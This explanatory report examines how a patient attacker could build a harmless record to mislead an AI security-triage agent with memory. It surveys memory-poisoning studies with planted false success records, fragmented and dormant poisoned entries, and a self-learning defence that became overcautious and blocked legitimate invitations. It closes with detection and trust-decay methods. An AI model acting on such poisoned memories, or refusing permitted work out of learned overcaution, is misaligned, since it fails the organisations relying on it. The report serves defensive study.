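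In the researchers' tests, this rule removed every malicious agent and no honest ones, but none of those attackers tried to build a good record first. In an appendix, He and colleagues consider an agent that behaves well at first to gain trust. They argue that the filter would catch its harmful messages and that the log would expose it soon after it changed. They did not test this, and in a footnote they describe the passage as a discussion and leave new attacks for future work.

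Under their removal rule, the log might reveal such an agent rather late. Suppose an agent sends one message per query and has a clean record for the last 20. Even if the system flagged every message from then on, the agent would have to send 17 bad ones to cross the 80 percent threshold. An attacker who needs only one harmful message would have finished long before. The group's safety would then depend on the message filter, which caught between 77 and 90 percent of malicious messages in the main tests.

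The system applies the same thresholds to every message, so a patient attacker gains no leniency by building a clean record. An agent that reads past cases before reaching a verdict has no such rule unless someone adds one.

Other researchers take the same threat more seriously. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), which describes a memory that several agents share, discusses an agent that works normally for a long time and then starts writing harmful entries. It ranks this as the hardest kind of memory attack to detect.

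### False successes in a lasting memory

Most of these experiments tested what a model does with a history it has just seen. A SOC's case history builds up over weeks, and the agent reads only the part its search returns. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) examined that search.

The target is a data-analysis agent that stores descriptions of completed tasks and looks up similar ones when it starts a new task. The attacker gives the agent a document containing code that, when run, creates a memory of 110 supposed past successes. A hundred describe sound work. The other ten describe unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a check and marking it as passed, and carry labels such as "validated" and "safe".

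The researchers then gave the agent 12 ordinary requests. It retrieved 48 records, and 23 of them (48 percent) were unsafe records the attacker had planted, although planted records made up only 9 percent of the memory. The agent retrieved them so often because the attacker had worded them to resemble common tasks.

Srivastava and He's figures measure only retrieval. They describe the result as a lasting change in the agent's behaviour but don't report how often the agent went on to take an unsafe shortcut. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises MemoryGraft and similar studies for testing their own versions of agents instead of the most advanced ones available.

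The ten records are false memories, since the agent never did the work they describe. Srivastava and He suggest that an agent sign each record of its own work with a secret key and ignore any record without a valid signature. This would stop the planted records but not an earned benign history, because the agent did handle the alerts from the quiet nights and would sign those records itself.

The retrieval result is more relevant to the service account because the attacker can make every quiet night resemble the planned theft. Even if a SOC has thousands of honest cases on file, an agent that searches for the closest matches to the final alert could still see mostly cases the attacker staged.

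### Records that do harm together

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, July 2026) tested ten language models with three types of memory on 1,227 cases. It measured how often retrieving a poisoned memory led a model to give the answer the attacker wanted.

The simplest attack uses one harmful record, such as a false note that a company's software has moved to an address the attacker controls. Another attack spreads the same idea over several records: the company has two environments for running its software, the new one is faster, and the new one is at the attacker's address. A dormant record has no effect until a particular task comes up, such as preparing the monthly financial report.

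One defence checked each record for consistency before storing it. Another combined a consistency check with filters for unusual records and gave less weight to unreliable sources.

| Type of attack | No defence | Check before storing | Combined defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful record | 45.4% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Several records that do harm together | 51.7% | 22.5% | 11.6% |
| A dormant record | 76.7% | 27.8% | 14.2% |

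Checking records before storing them stopped about nine-tenths of the otherwise successful attacks that used a single harmful record, but only a little over half of those that needed several. Gao and colleagues explain that the check examines each record alone, and each fragment looks plausible by itself. A stricter check would also reject useful information, since a company may really have two environments.

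The fragments worked only if the agent retrieved all of them together. In 38.6 percent of these cases, the fragments got into the memory but the agent never retrieved the full set. When the agent did retrieve them all, they caused the wrong answer 83.6 percent of the time. An earned benign history doesn't depend on retrieving the full set, because any three of the thirty closed cases support the same conclusion as all thirty.

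The fragments still differ from an earned history because one of them falsely presents the attacker's address as the company's own. When the researchers removed the fragments, 88.9 percent of the wrong answers became right. A record of quiet nights contains no false entry, so a check that misses a falsehood spread over three records would have even less to find there.

Attacks that arrived through a tool's output or another agent's message did more damage than those a user typed in. Much of a SOC's case history arrives in the same two ways. Models were most vulnerable when their memory kept each record whole, and less so when it split records into separate facts.

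### A defence that learns from attacks

*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) comes closest to testing this question on a defence with a memory. It studies Self-Evolving Defense (SED), a program that protects an agent from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent did something harmful. If so, SED writes a general rule against such behaviour and applies it to later tasks.

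In the main experiment, the protected agent used Slack, a workplace messaging service, and followed a hidden instruction to add an outsider to a private channel. SED correctly detected the attack, but the rule it wrote was often far too broad and classified adding anyone to a channel as dangerous.

Noor and Jiang then gave the agent five legitimate tasks that involved adding or inviting people, and repeated the experiment ten times. The agent completed all 50 tasks without the poisoned episode, but only 18 after that one episode. Its performance on unrelated tasks didn't drop, and the original attack failed in all 60 further attempts. The episode had made the defence overcautious but no easier to get past. In a triage agent, the equivalent failure would be escalating harmless alerts.

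The result depends on the agent following the hidden instruction. Three of the five models screened resisted it, so SED had no attack to learn from with those models. SED could also go wrong without an attacker, because its judge sometimes marked legitimate actions as harmful. In a second run of the experiment, the agent succeeded on 52 percent of legitimate tasks. Showing SED a similar harmless example when it wrote a rule raised that to 82 percent.

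The researchers also tried five ways to weaken SED's protection, and all of them failed:

- They tried to get the attacker's instruction copied into a rule, but SED wrote only a general warning.
- They added many other memories to crowd out a useful rule, but SED still found it.
- They added related rules in the hope that SED would merge them into an unsafe one, but it kept or strengthened its protection.
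- They planted false reports of harmful actions in a tool's output, but the judge looked at what the agent had actually done and was not fooled in any of ten cases.
- They split a harmful act into steps that each looked harmless, but the judge recognised the combined harm in all three cases.

The last of these most closely resembles a patient attacker. The judge caught all three attacks, which is encouraging but weak evidence, because a judge that caught only half of such attacks would still catch all three one time in eight. The judge also reviews one episode at a time, so it could presumably see all the steps together, whereas a SOC agent may see the steps of a real attack as separate alerts, weeks apart.

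The attempt at crowding out failed because SED retrieves rules by relevance rather than age. Elastic's Pattern Finder looks only at recent cases, so it lacks this protection.

SED also has a more basic protection that many security agents lack. In this experiment, it learned only from episodes that its judge had marked as harmful, so an attacker couldn't have built a good record in its memory by behaving harmlessly. Noor and Jiang's results therefore don't show how an agent would fare if it also learned from alerts that analysts had closed as benign.

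Noor and Jiang describe two other studies from 2026 in which agents learned the wrong lesson from sound experience. In one, OEP, the agents drew overcautious rules from experiences that were correct where they happened but didn't apply elsewhere. In the other, SkillPoison, the attacker took successful work and removed the conditions that had made it safe, so the agent later did harm by repeating it in a different setting. The note about Emily Eaton and certutil similarly loses its conditions.

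### Has anyone tested a security agent this way?

None of these experiments gave a security agent memory that lasts across sessions and then exposed it to a source that had earned a harmless record. A single query of a large public archive of research papers found no such test either, though it may have missed one. The search did not cover news reports or companies' own accounts of attacks, so it does not show whether such an attack has already happened. An attack could also be hard to recognise, because the stored records would all be accurate and the agent's verdict would look reasonable.

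Two other studies each contain part of the required test. *MemoryDojo* (2026) follows agents with memory through a series of sessions, but its attacker acts only once, by inserting a malicious text, so there is no build-up period. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) uses security alerts, though simplified and artificial ones. However, its attacker tampers with the language model itself rather than the history the model reads.

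## When does it pay an attacker to wait?

Even if a harmless record would mislead a security agent, an attacker must decide whether building one is worth the effort. Each day without an attack may improve the record, but it also gives someone another chance to discover the attacker.

### A record has to be spent

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a similar choice. A listener has to decide whether to trust an adviser without knowing whether the adviser is a friend or an enemy, and can judge only by the adviser's actions. An enemy therefore gives accurate and useful advice until the stakes are high enough to make a lie worthwhile. The lie then reveals the adviser as an enemy and ends the listener's trust.

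A friend benefits from being trusted for as long as the relationship lasts, but an enemy gains only by betraying that trust. In the invented case of the stolen service account, the attacker gains nothing from weeks of copying old brochures unless they go on to copy the customer database. The defender is also worse off than the listener in Sobel's model, who at least gets good advice while the enemy builds trust. A SOC gets nothing from the copied brochures and may spend hours checking them.

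How high the stakes must be depends partly on how long the advantage will last. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, studied this for secret ways into a target's computers, such as a software flaw that nobody else knows about. They compared the choice to deciding when to use a double agent. In their model, Stealth (*S*) is the probability that the resource will still work next year if the attacker uses it now, and Persistence (*P*) is the same probability if the attacker holds back. The attacker acts only when the current stakes *s* reach a threshold *T*. The resource is then worth

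*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *G*(*T*) / [1 − *wP* + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *w*(*P* − *S*)],

where *G*(*T*) is the average gain from using it and *w* is the present value of a dollar gained next year, which they set at 0.9.

For a harmless record that one theft would destroy, *S* is zero. Suppose the roll of a die sets the stakes each year. If *P* is 0.1, the formula favours acting on any roll, because the record will probably be gone by next year. If *P* is 1, the attacker should wait for a 5 or a 6. If the six stakes are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the attacker should wait for the 32.

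Axelrod and Iliev expect criminals who sell stolen card details to act at once, because the stakes are much the same from day to day. States have more reason to wait, because the most important international events are rare and matter far more than ordinary ones. A harmless record gives an attacker another reason to wait because, unlike a software flaw, it can become more useful over time.

### What each extra day costs

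Suppose an attack has a 30 percent chance of success today and would have an 80 percent chance after 50 harmless days. Each day, the defenders have a probability *h* of discovering the attacker, which would end the attempt. The chance of surviving the wait and then succeeding is

0.8 × (1 − *h*)^50.

If the daily risk is 1 percent, the attacker has a 60.5 percent chance of surviving and a 48 percent chance of surviving and succeeding. Waiting is clearly better than attacking at once. At 3 percent a day, the combined chance is only 17 percent, so waiting is a mistake. The two choices are equally good when

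*h* = 1 − (0.3/0.8)^(1/50),

which is about 1.9 percent.

The attacker can also strike partway through the build-up. If the chance of success starts at 30 percent and rises by one percentage point a day, and the daily risk of discovery is 2 percent, waiting all 50 days gives a 29 percent chance, slightly worse than attacking immediately. Attacking after 20 days gives 33 percent. Waiting another day is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than the risk of discovery takes away. The proportional gain shrinks over time, from about a thirtieth on the first day to about an eightieth on the last. Better detection may therefore lead the attacker to shorten the build-up rather than skip it.

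The 30 and 80 percent figures are invented, and a real attacker would have to guess both. The risk of waiting is easier to compare. An idle domain outside the victim's network carries almost no daily risk, because it does nothing the victim could notice. If the attacker had a 1 percent chance of losing it each year, rather than each day, a two-year wait like the SolarWinds attackers' would reduce the chance of success by about 2 percent.

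Waiting is much riskier with a stolen account than with a domain. The account's owner may change the password, or an administrator may ask why a backup program is sending files to an unfamiliar domain. The attacker could reduce the risk by leaving the account idle, but an idle account builds no record of harmless copies, and somebody may investigate each copy the attacker makes. Defenders should therefore expect some attackers to combine a domain that is years old with account activity that began only weeks ago.

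### How long intruders stay undetected

Dwell time is the number of days an intruder is present before anyone detects them. *M-Trends 2026* reports a median of 14 days for the investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, carried out in 2025. The median was 11 days in 2024 and 416 days in 2011.

If the risk of discovery were the same every day, each median would correspond to a particular daily risk, and the break-even risk in the example would correspond to a median of about 35 days.

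| Intrusions in 2025 | Median dwell time | Equivalent daily risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 9 days | 7.4% |
| All | 14 days | 4.8% |
| Espionage | 122 days | 0.6% |
| North Korean IT workers | 122 days | 0.6% |

These categories only roughly separate extortion groups from state-backed ones. Some groups extort money without ransomware, and Mandiant encountered six North Korean groups stealing money for their government. Still, the difference is large and in the direction Axelrod and Iliev's model predicts.

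The conversion to daily risk is less reliable, because many intruders reveal themselves. Attackers announced 44 percent of the ransomware cases, usually by demanding payment, and the median dwell time in those cases was five days. *Nowhere, man* (2026), which covers 661 of the security company Sophos's own cases, reports a similar pattern. Data theft came about 79 hours after the start of an attack, and detection came less than two hours after the theft. This suggests that the theft itself often exposed the attacker, and that an intruder who had not yet stolen anything might have gone undetected for longer.

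Sophos's overall median was only three days. Most of its cases came from customers whose systems it was already monitoring, and 84 percent of the organisations had fewer than 1,000 employees. Sophos does not give a separate median for state-backed groups.

Mandiant's distribution of dwell times gives a better idea of the risk to a patient intruder. In 2025, 38.3 percent of intrusions lasted more than a month and 11.6 percent lasted more than six months. About 30 percent of the intruders who got through the first month were therefore still undetected at six months, an average detection risk of roughly 0.8 percent a day. At that rate, waiting would be worthwhile in the example. But intruders who last a month are probably more careful than the rest, or in networks with weaker monitoring, so a typical thief with a stolen password could not expect a risk that low. The data also leave out intrusions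 that nobody has found.

An attacker can wait in some places inside a network almost as safely as on an idle domain. The executive edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives an average dwell time of 393 days in cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that spies install on network equipment that cannot run ordinary security software. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find the backdoor they often cannot tell how the intruder got in. However, a device that nobody monitors also produces no harmless alerts for a security agent to remember, so hiding there does little to build a record.

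The North Korean IT workers are closer to the invented case. They get jobs under false or stolen identities and send revenue to the regime, and several remained undetected for more than a year. They can build a genuine record of ordinary work under these identities. But unlike Sobel's enemy, they earn a salary from the start, so they can profit without ever exploiting the trust they have earned.

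Mandiant attributes the long dwell times to intruders' efforts to avoid detection. Its figures show that some attackers go undetected long enough that they could spend several months building a harmless record, but not that any of them stayed to influence an agent's memory.

### Earning trust again, or starting under a new name

In Sobel's model, a lie ends the enemy's credibility. Many online reputation systems let participants regain trust, since honest participants sometimes make mistakes. Salehi-Abari and White (2010) describe a "con-man attack" that exploits this. The attacker cooperates until trust is high, cheats once, and then cooperates until trust has recovered. In earlier experiments, they found that three published trust models were vulnerable to this cycle. Other researchers call it an on-off attack.

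An attacker with a ruined reputation can also start again under a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied communities in which people can change their identities freely. Cooperation can survive there if newcomers accept worse treatment until they have established a good reputation. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population of randomly matched players who occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement produces much more cooperation. Honest newcomers are treated worse too, because nobody can distinguish them from cheats who have come back under new names.

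Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, works out how high the dues must be in a simple market. A seller receives 1 for each product that buyers trust and spends *e* to make it well. Money received one period later is worth *δ* as much. Cheating saves *e* now but forces the seller to pay *A* for a new name next period, so honesty pays only if

*A* > *e*/*δ*.

If good work costs 0.4 and *δ* is 0.9, a new name has to cost more than 0.44.

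Blocking new domains for a month, as some companies do, is a form of dues. It works well against attackers who need many domains and earn little from each. It is unlikely to deter someone who wants a valuable customer database, because one theft could be worth far more than the registration fee and a month's wait. An attacker can also let a hundred domains age at the same time, so needing more domains doesn't lengthen the delay.

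A stolen account is harder to replace than a domain, but it comes with the good record its owner built. An attacker who takes over an account with five years of honest work starts with a better record than any newcomer could earn in a few weeks.

### How quickly should trust fade?

A security team can limit the value of old behaviour by letting trust fade. Suppose an agent gives each account a trust score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an account it knows nothing about, and updates the score every night:

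new score = *f* × old score + (1 − *f*) × tonight's mark

The mark is 1 for a harmless night, 0 for a harmful one and 0.5 for a night without activity. The forgetting factor *f* determines how much of the old score remains. The old score loses half its influence in about a week when *f* is 0.9 and in about ten weeks when *f* is 0.99.

| | *f* = 0.9 | *f* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless nights needed to rise from 0.5 to 0.9 | 16 | 161 |
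| Idle nights before that score falls below 0.7 | 7 | 70 |
| Harmless nights needed to return to 0.9 after one noticed theft | 6 | 8 |
| The same, if a noticed theft resets the score to zero | 22 | 230 |

The short memory fills and lapses quickly, like Microsoft Sentinel's 10-day baseline and Elastic's 30-day look-up. An attacker has to wait 16 nights under the short memory and 161 under the long one. At the break-even risk of 1.9 percent a day, about 73 percent of attackers would survive the shorter wait, but only about 4 percent would survive the longer one.

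The long memory is therefore much better against an attacker who starts without a record and is exposed every day, but worse against one who takes over somebody else's good record. Suppose a company stops using a service account that has a perfect score and forgets to delete it. The score falls below 0.7 after nine nights with the short memory and after 92 with the long one, and anyone who steals the account before then inherits the trust.

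Bad records also fade. After a reset to zero, the score of an attacker who does nothing will be back above 0.4 after 16 nights with the short memory, or 161 nights with the long one.

The third row of the table shows why the con-man attack works. If a noticed theft counts as only one bad night, about a week of good behaviour makes up for it under either memory. Designers of trust systems have tried to prevent this by changing how scores respond to time and recent conduct. Yu, Li and Liu proposed an adaptive forgetting scheme for networks in which devices relay one another's messages, and it resisted on-off attacks in their simulations. *An Efficient Recommendation Filtering-based Trust Model for Securing Internet of Things* (2025) combines the average score in a window with a measure of time, so that the provider's latest behaviour does not change the score too abruptly.

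A simpler remedy is to make trust easier to lose than to gain, as in the last row. The attacker then needs much longer to rebuild trust before a second theft, and honest accounts suffer little harm if the team rarely mistakes their work for an attack. But the attacker in the invented case needs to steal the customer database only once, and the score is still 0.9 when the agent checks it that night, however severe the penalty. The penalty also applies only if somebody notices the theft. If the agent closes the alert as harmless, the theft counts as another good night and the score goes up.

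## How can defenders tell an earned history from an ordinary one?

An analyst who reviews closed cases during the build-up period will find nothing wrong with them, because nothing harmful has happened yet. Suppose a SOC audits a random 5 percent of its closures, and an attacker has set off 50 alerts with harmless copies. The chance that the auditors pick at least one of the 50 is

1 − 0.95^50,

or 92 percent. But the auditor would see some old brochures and confirm that the closure was right. When the attacker finally copies the customer database and the agent closes that alert too, the chance that anyone audits it is still 5 percent. The earlier audits may even have made things worse, if the case history now records that a second person agreed.

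The same audits would work much better if the auditor also asked the account's owner to say who had ordered the copy. The 92 percent would then be the chance of catching the attacker before the theft. Asking the owner takes longer, though, and it doesn't help with an outside domain, because the SOC usually can't identify the domain's owner.

Otherwise, defenders have to look at the record as a whole. An earned history may drift steadily from an old level, differ from the records of similar accounts, contain an action the account has never taken before, or show a burst of activity after a long idle period, but honest activity also produces all of these patterns.

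### Comparing an account with its own past

In the service account example, the learned limit failed because the mean rose with the attacker's volume. A lagged check compares each night's volume with an older mean, which the attacker has had less time to raise.

Suppose the software keeps its 50 MB margin above the current mean and adds a second alarm for any night more than 100 MB above the mean of 30 days earlier. During the first month, the second alarm uses the starting mean of 100 MB, so it sounds when a night's volume exceeds 200 MB. The attacker's volume starts at 150 MB and rises by 5 MB a night, so it sets off the second alarm on night 12, at 205 MB. Without that alarm, the attacker would have reached 400 MB on night 51.

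An attacker who knows about the check can still get past it by levelling off at 200 MB until the older mean begins to rise. Under both rules, the attacker can first send 400 MB on night 104. If the risk of discovery is 2 percent a day, the attacker has about a 12 percent chance of lasting that long, compared with 36 percent for the shorter wait.

Legitimate growth also sets off this alarm. The mean trails a steadily growing volume by about ten nights' growth, and the reference is 30 nights older than the mean, so the volume settles at 40 nights' growth above the reference. Any account that grows by more than 2.5 MB a night will therefore eventually exceed the 100 MB limit, whether the cause is an attacker or a company that is hiring quickly. A permanent jump is more annoying, because if a second office joins the backup and the volume goes from 100 to 250 MB, the alarm will sound every night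 for about a month. A fixed reference would hold the attacker at 200 MB permanently, but the second office would then set off the alarm every night indefinitely.

### Adding up small excesses

The lagged check still looks at one night at a time. A cumulative-sum test, which factories have long used for quality control, adds up small excesses over many nights. Suppose the account's honest volume averages 100 MB with a standard deviation of 20 MB. Each night, the software calculates

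new sum = max(0, old sum + tonight's volume − 110)

and sounds an alarm if the sum exceeds 100 MB. The figure of 110 is the mean plus an allowance of 10 MB, half the size of the rise that the team wants to catch quickly. On ordinary nights, the allowance pulls the sum back towards zero.

The sum can't go below zero, so a patient attacker can't use a year of quiet nights to offset a later rise. In the running example, the sum is 40 MB after the first night, 85 MB after the second and 135 MB after the third, which triggers the alarm.

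*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives the average wait before an alarm for a test with these settings and for a plain limit three standard deviations from the mean. Both watch for falls as well as rises. The table applies these results to the service account. Its last two columns show how much extra data an attacker could send before an alarm, calculated by multiplying the nightly excess by the average wait.

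| Excess per night | Nights to an alarm, plain limit | Nights to an alarm, cumulative sum | Extra data, plain limit | Extra data, cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | – | – |
| 10 MB | 155 | 38 | 1,550 MB | 380 MB |
| 20 MB | 44 | 10 | 880 MB | 210 MB |
| 40 MB | 6.3 | 4.0 | 250 MB | 160 MB |
| 60 MB | 2.0 | 2.6 | 120 MB | 150 MB |

The cumulative sum is far better than the plain limit at catching small changes but a little slower with large ones, such as a sudden theft, so operators often run both, according to the chapter. The cumulative sum needs only one stored number per account. *Graph-Spectral Fusion of Wavelet Packets and Higher-Order Statistics for Anomaly Detection* (2026) adds one to a detector for industrial sensors, because a single reading may not reveal an attack that develops gradually.

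At one false alarm per account every 465 nights, a company with 1,000 service accounts would get about two a day. That rate also assumes that honest volumes never change. If a backup permanently grows by 10 MB, the test will sound an alarm after about 38 nights on average, just as it would if an attacker sent an extra 10 MB. Somebody then has to decide whether to reset the reference to the new level. An analyst who finds only brochures in the attacker's files and resets the reference has raised the attacker's baseline.

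An attacker also gets more data out by going slowly. In the table, the total is 380 MB at 10 MB a night and 150 MB at 60 MB a night. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) studies an attacker who exploits this. It defines damage as the size of the change multiplied by the average delay before detection, and lets the attacker choose a smaller change when the defender tolerates fewer false alarms. The usual proofs that the cumulative sum is the best test assume a fixed change, so they don't cover this attacker. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) treats the same problem for measurements that arrive at intervals, as nightly totals do.

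### Comparing an account with its peers

A peer comparison separates some honest growth from an attack. Each night, the software subtracts the median volume of a group of similar accounts from the volume of the account it is checking. If four accounts in a group of five stay near 100 MB, the median stays there too, whatever the fifth one does. On day 12, the attacker's 205 MB is about 105 MB above the median. Unlike the lagged reference, the median does not rise to match the attacker's volume if the attacker waits.

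If new software doubles everybody's backups, comparing each account with its own past will raise an alarm for all five accounts, while comparing it with its peers will raise none. But the peer comparison raises a false alarm about any account whose work legitimately differs, such as the only one that serves a department that has just doubled in size. The team then has to make an exception for that account, and the exception also covers an attacker who steals it.

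The impressions of human colleagues may be a poor substitute for measured differences. In *HBEE*, Ferrel (2026) simulated a company of 100 employees, all played by a language model. The employees exchanged messages and could name someone they suspected. In most runs, one of them was an insider trying to steal information. Ferrel had predicted that an insider told to be cautious and unremarkable would still attract more suspicion than a random innocent colleague. Instead, no colleagues suspected the median insider, while two suspected the median innocent employee.

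The instructions did not detectably change the insider's rank in the simulation's behaviour analytics. Ferrel limits the claim to the simulator, where messages were spread much more evenly among employees than in real company email. Within that limit, the result is still plausible, since an employee told not to stand out gives colleagues little to suspect.

### First times in a trusted record

An account with a long clean record can still do something new. To detect this, the software keeps a list of the combinations it has seen, such as this account with that server, or this account at that hour, and flags any combination not on the list. It can also flag a total volume far above the highest so far.

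In the invented case, the attacker has rehearsed the hour, the tool and the destination. If the volume of data sent has also grown to match the final theft, the only new thing on the last night is that the account reads the customer database. A check that records only where data goes would miss the theft, but one that also records which database tables the account reads would flag it. The attacker could rehearse that step too, by reading a few customer records some weeks earlier, but this would set off the alert while the damage was still small. If an analyst dismissed that alert, the check would no longer flag the final read as new.

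Honest employees do new things all the time, so alerts on new behaviour produce false alarms. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured how many in a simulated company with 200 people, 35 sources of logs and 26 types of attack. Baselines that flagged new combinations and unusual volumes detected 56 percent of the attacks but raised 317 false alarms a day. When Canale counted only the highest-scoring alerts, with a limit of ten false alarms a day, the baselines detected 7 percent. A product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday increased the false alarms to 393 a day.

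A signal that fires the first time a program appears can become almost useless when employees install a lot of new software. One of Canale's systems gives less weight to signals that fire often, which is normally a good way to reduce noise. It found 70 percent of attacks that used a new malicious program when employees installed no other new software, but only 5 percent when they installed 300 harmless new programs a day.

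The problem is larger in real records. Canale also used 58 days of login data from Los Alamos National Laboratory, collected while a red team (people who attack a network with its owner's permission) was at work. The baselines' first-time signals fired 32,000 times a day. Of the 509,128 connections that had not appeared in the first week, 511, or about one in a thousand, belonged to the red team. A simple score based on how many connections the users and computers already had ranked a red-team connection above an ordinary new one only 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

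More specific baselines can catch many attacks that other systems miss. In the simulation, 39 attacks were bulk reads or copies that appeared in only one log, and every system with a tolerable number of false alarms missed them. Canale then added baselines for each combination of account, table and hour of day, and similar ones for data copied between sites. These found 29 of the 39 without adding false alarms. Versions that ignored the hour raised alarms about legitimate nightly backups. Canale wrote the new baselines after seeing which attacks had escaped, so they may do less well on unfamiliar attacks. After the service account's six weeks of copies at 2 a.m., the hour would not help detect its attack, but the table still would, because a history of reading brochures doesn't make reading customer records look normal.

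### Idle periods, bursts and a second signal

The software compares an account's or domain's recent activity with its activity over the preceding months to find a long idle period followed by a burst. This would flag a stolen account that nobody had used for a year, but also a program that prepares the annual tax return or one that runs only in a disaster drill.

The detector that Liu and colleagues built for domains shows how much honest activity fits this pattern. Its daily list had 26,000 domains, of which 3.8 percent, or about 990, were malicious. That is 1 malicious domain for every 25 others. At one minute per domain, checking a day's list would take 54 people a full eight-hour shift.

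A second signal can shorten the list, but only if it is much more common among the malicious domains than among the harmless ones that the first signal has already flagged. The odds that a domain is malicious are 990 to 25,000 before the second signal. If it appears in a share *a* of the malicious domains and a share *b* of the others, the odds among those that show both signals are

(990 × *a*) to (25,000 × *b*).

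For half of the remaining domains to be malicious, *a* has to be about 25 times *b*. The table assumes that the second signal appears in 80 percent of the malicious domains.

| Share of harmless domains with the second signal | Malicious domains left | Harmless domains left | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 790 | 5,000 | 14% |
| 5% | 790 | 1,250 | 39% |
| 1% | 790 | 250 | 76% |

Liu and colleagues' second signal, machine-generated subdomains, left only about two domains a day. Even if both were always malicious, the whole system would find only two of every 990, so it could not serve as a general filter for aged domains.

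Independence matters because the shares in the formula apply only to domains already on the list. A second company's measurement of the same traffic burst would exist for nearly all of those domains, both malicious and harmless, so it would hardly change the odds. Nor would the usual hour and volume of the service account's copies. A work order requesting the copies would be independent evidence if the attacker can't write one.

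In Canale's simulation, one method of combining signals found 62 percent of attacks with 290 false alarms a day when any two rules could corroborate each other. Requiring independent corroboration from different detectors cut false alarms to 78 a day and detection to 58 percent. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) also reports fewer false alarms on CERT r4.2, a set of employee logs with malicious insiders among the users. A version that required behavioural, email and sequence-based evidence raised 6.32 false alarms a day, compared with 79.72 for simple rules and thresholds. The CERT data is synthetic, although the paper describes it as real enterprise data.

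### Recent results for slow attacks and insiders

Recent tests show how many attacks detectors miss when they have to keep false alarms low.

| Data | Method | Attacks found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT r4.2, synthetic | Canale's separate baselines | 89% of insiders | 291 a day |
| CERT r4.2, synthetic | Canale's combined signals | 46–47% of insiders | 1.5–5.4 a day |
| Los Alamos logins, real | Canale's combined signals, with a neural network that scores new connections | 19 of 169 red-team cases, all through one alert | 7.5 a day |
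| CERT r6.2, synthetic | A committee of detectors | Up to 28.3% of insiders before data left | 1.54% of honest users |

The Los Alamos result is the most sobering because it comes from real data, but those data contain only one kind of log. Much of the strength of Canale's methods comes from linking several kinds, so a company with richer records might do better.

Weak anomalies can be useful when combined. Canale planted groups of three weak anomalies, a few hours apart, in the activity of the same person or service, such as a login at an odd hour, a new device and a small rise in the amount of data read. A system that added up the evidence for each account found 70 percent of the groups, with 30 false alarms a day across the company.

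The same system's memory lasts hours rather than weeks, and lengthening it even to a day made detection worse. An account's risk score in the system fades by half over a set time. When Canale increased that time from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day, and the share of attacks found within a limit of ten false alarms fell from 56 to 33 percent, because harmless oddities accumulated faster than evidence of attacks. Canale concludes that slow attacks need a separate detector covering a longer period, but built neither that detector nor a peer comparison. Most of the simulated periods lasted two days or less, and none gave an attacker six weeks to earn a record.

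Language models can connect the steps of an attack when they can see all of them. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a test with synthetic company records, all ten models pieced together the preparations of an insider who copied files in bulk, created an archive and moved it elsewhere. Each of those steps looks at least slightly suspicious, unlike routine activity such as another night of brochures. Eight models also listed a phone scam victim's login as an anomaly, which it was, although the employee was not the threat.

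The committee in the last row of the table comes from *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026). Its 25 detectors watch each user and recommend a response, from doing nothing to suspending access. The test had 4,000 users, five of them malicious. The best result came at the most lenient threshold tested, with three detectors compromised. On average, the committee stopped 1.4 of the five insiders before any data left and acted against about 62 honest users. With nine detectors compromised, it stopped 17.5 percent of the insiders in time. The other two methods in the comparison stopped almost none.

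Here too, the system acted against honest users whose behaviour changed. The researchers shifted that behaviour partway through, as a merger or a move to new systems might, and earlier shifts led the system to act against more of these users. They suggest relearning normal behaviour after a planned merger, though the new baseline would include the behaviour of any intruder who was already inside.

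The researchers also assumed that the simulated insiders were impulsive and overvalued immediate rewards. Without that assumption, detection came 1.7 to 4.5 days later. The researchers acknowledge that a patient insider could stay within the ordinary variation of honest users by taking data more slowly, but argue that documented insiders don't seem to behave this way. That may be true of disgruntled employees, but it is a less safe assumption about state-backed intruders with stolen accounts, some of whom have stayed in networks for years.

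## What should a benign history be allowed to decide?

Even good detection will miss some patient attackers, so a SOC also has to limit how much a clean record can affect alerts about an account or domain. The record could change an alert's place in the queue, lower its severity, count as one of several reasons to close it, or be enough on its own to close it.

### Four levels of authority

If a team can read only 40 of the day's 100 alerts, letting history order the queue can have the same effect as letting it close alerts, because an alert moved from 30th place to 60th stays open but goes unread. In Canale's simulation, a team that opened only the ten highest-ranked case files each day found 46 percent of attacks with one ranking method and 21 percent with another. A team that ignores history when ordering the queue loses an easy way to put unfamiliar activity first. It could instead use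 history and reserve a few reviews a day for alerts near the bottom.

Lowering an alert's severity spares analysts urgent calls about routine jobs, but it can also get the alert past other safeguards. Suppose a person must review any alert with a severity of 70 or more, and a clean record takes off up to 20 points. An alert that starts at 80 can drop to 60, and the agent may then close it without review. The team can prevent this by applying the 70-point threshold to the original severity.

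If history can support closing a case but can't justify it alone, the attacker also needs the other evidence to look harmless. In the invented example of the stolen service account, much of it would, because the attacker also shaped the baseline and the domain's reputation. But forbidding agents to use history even as support could make them agree with analysts less often, since closed cases were part of the added context that improved agreement between Elastic's agents and its analysts.

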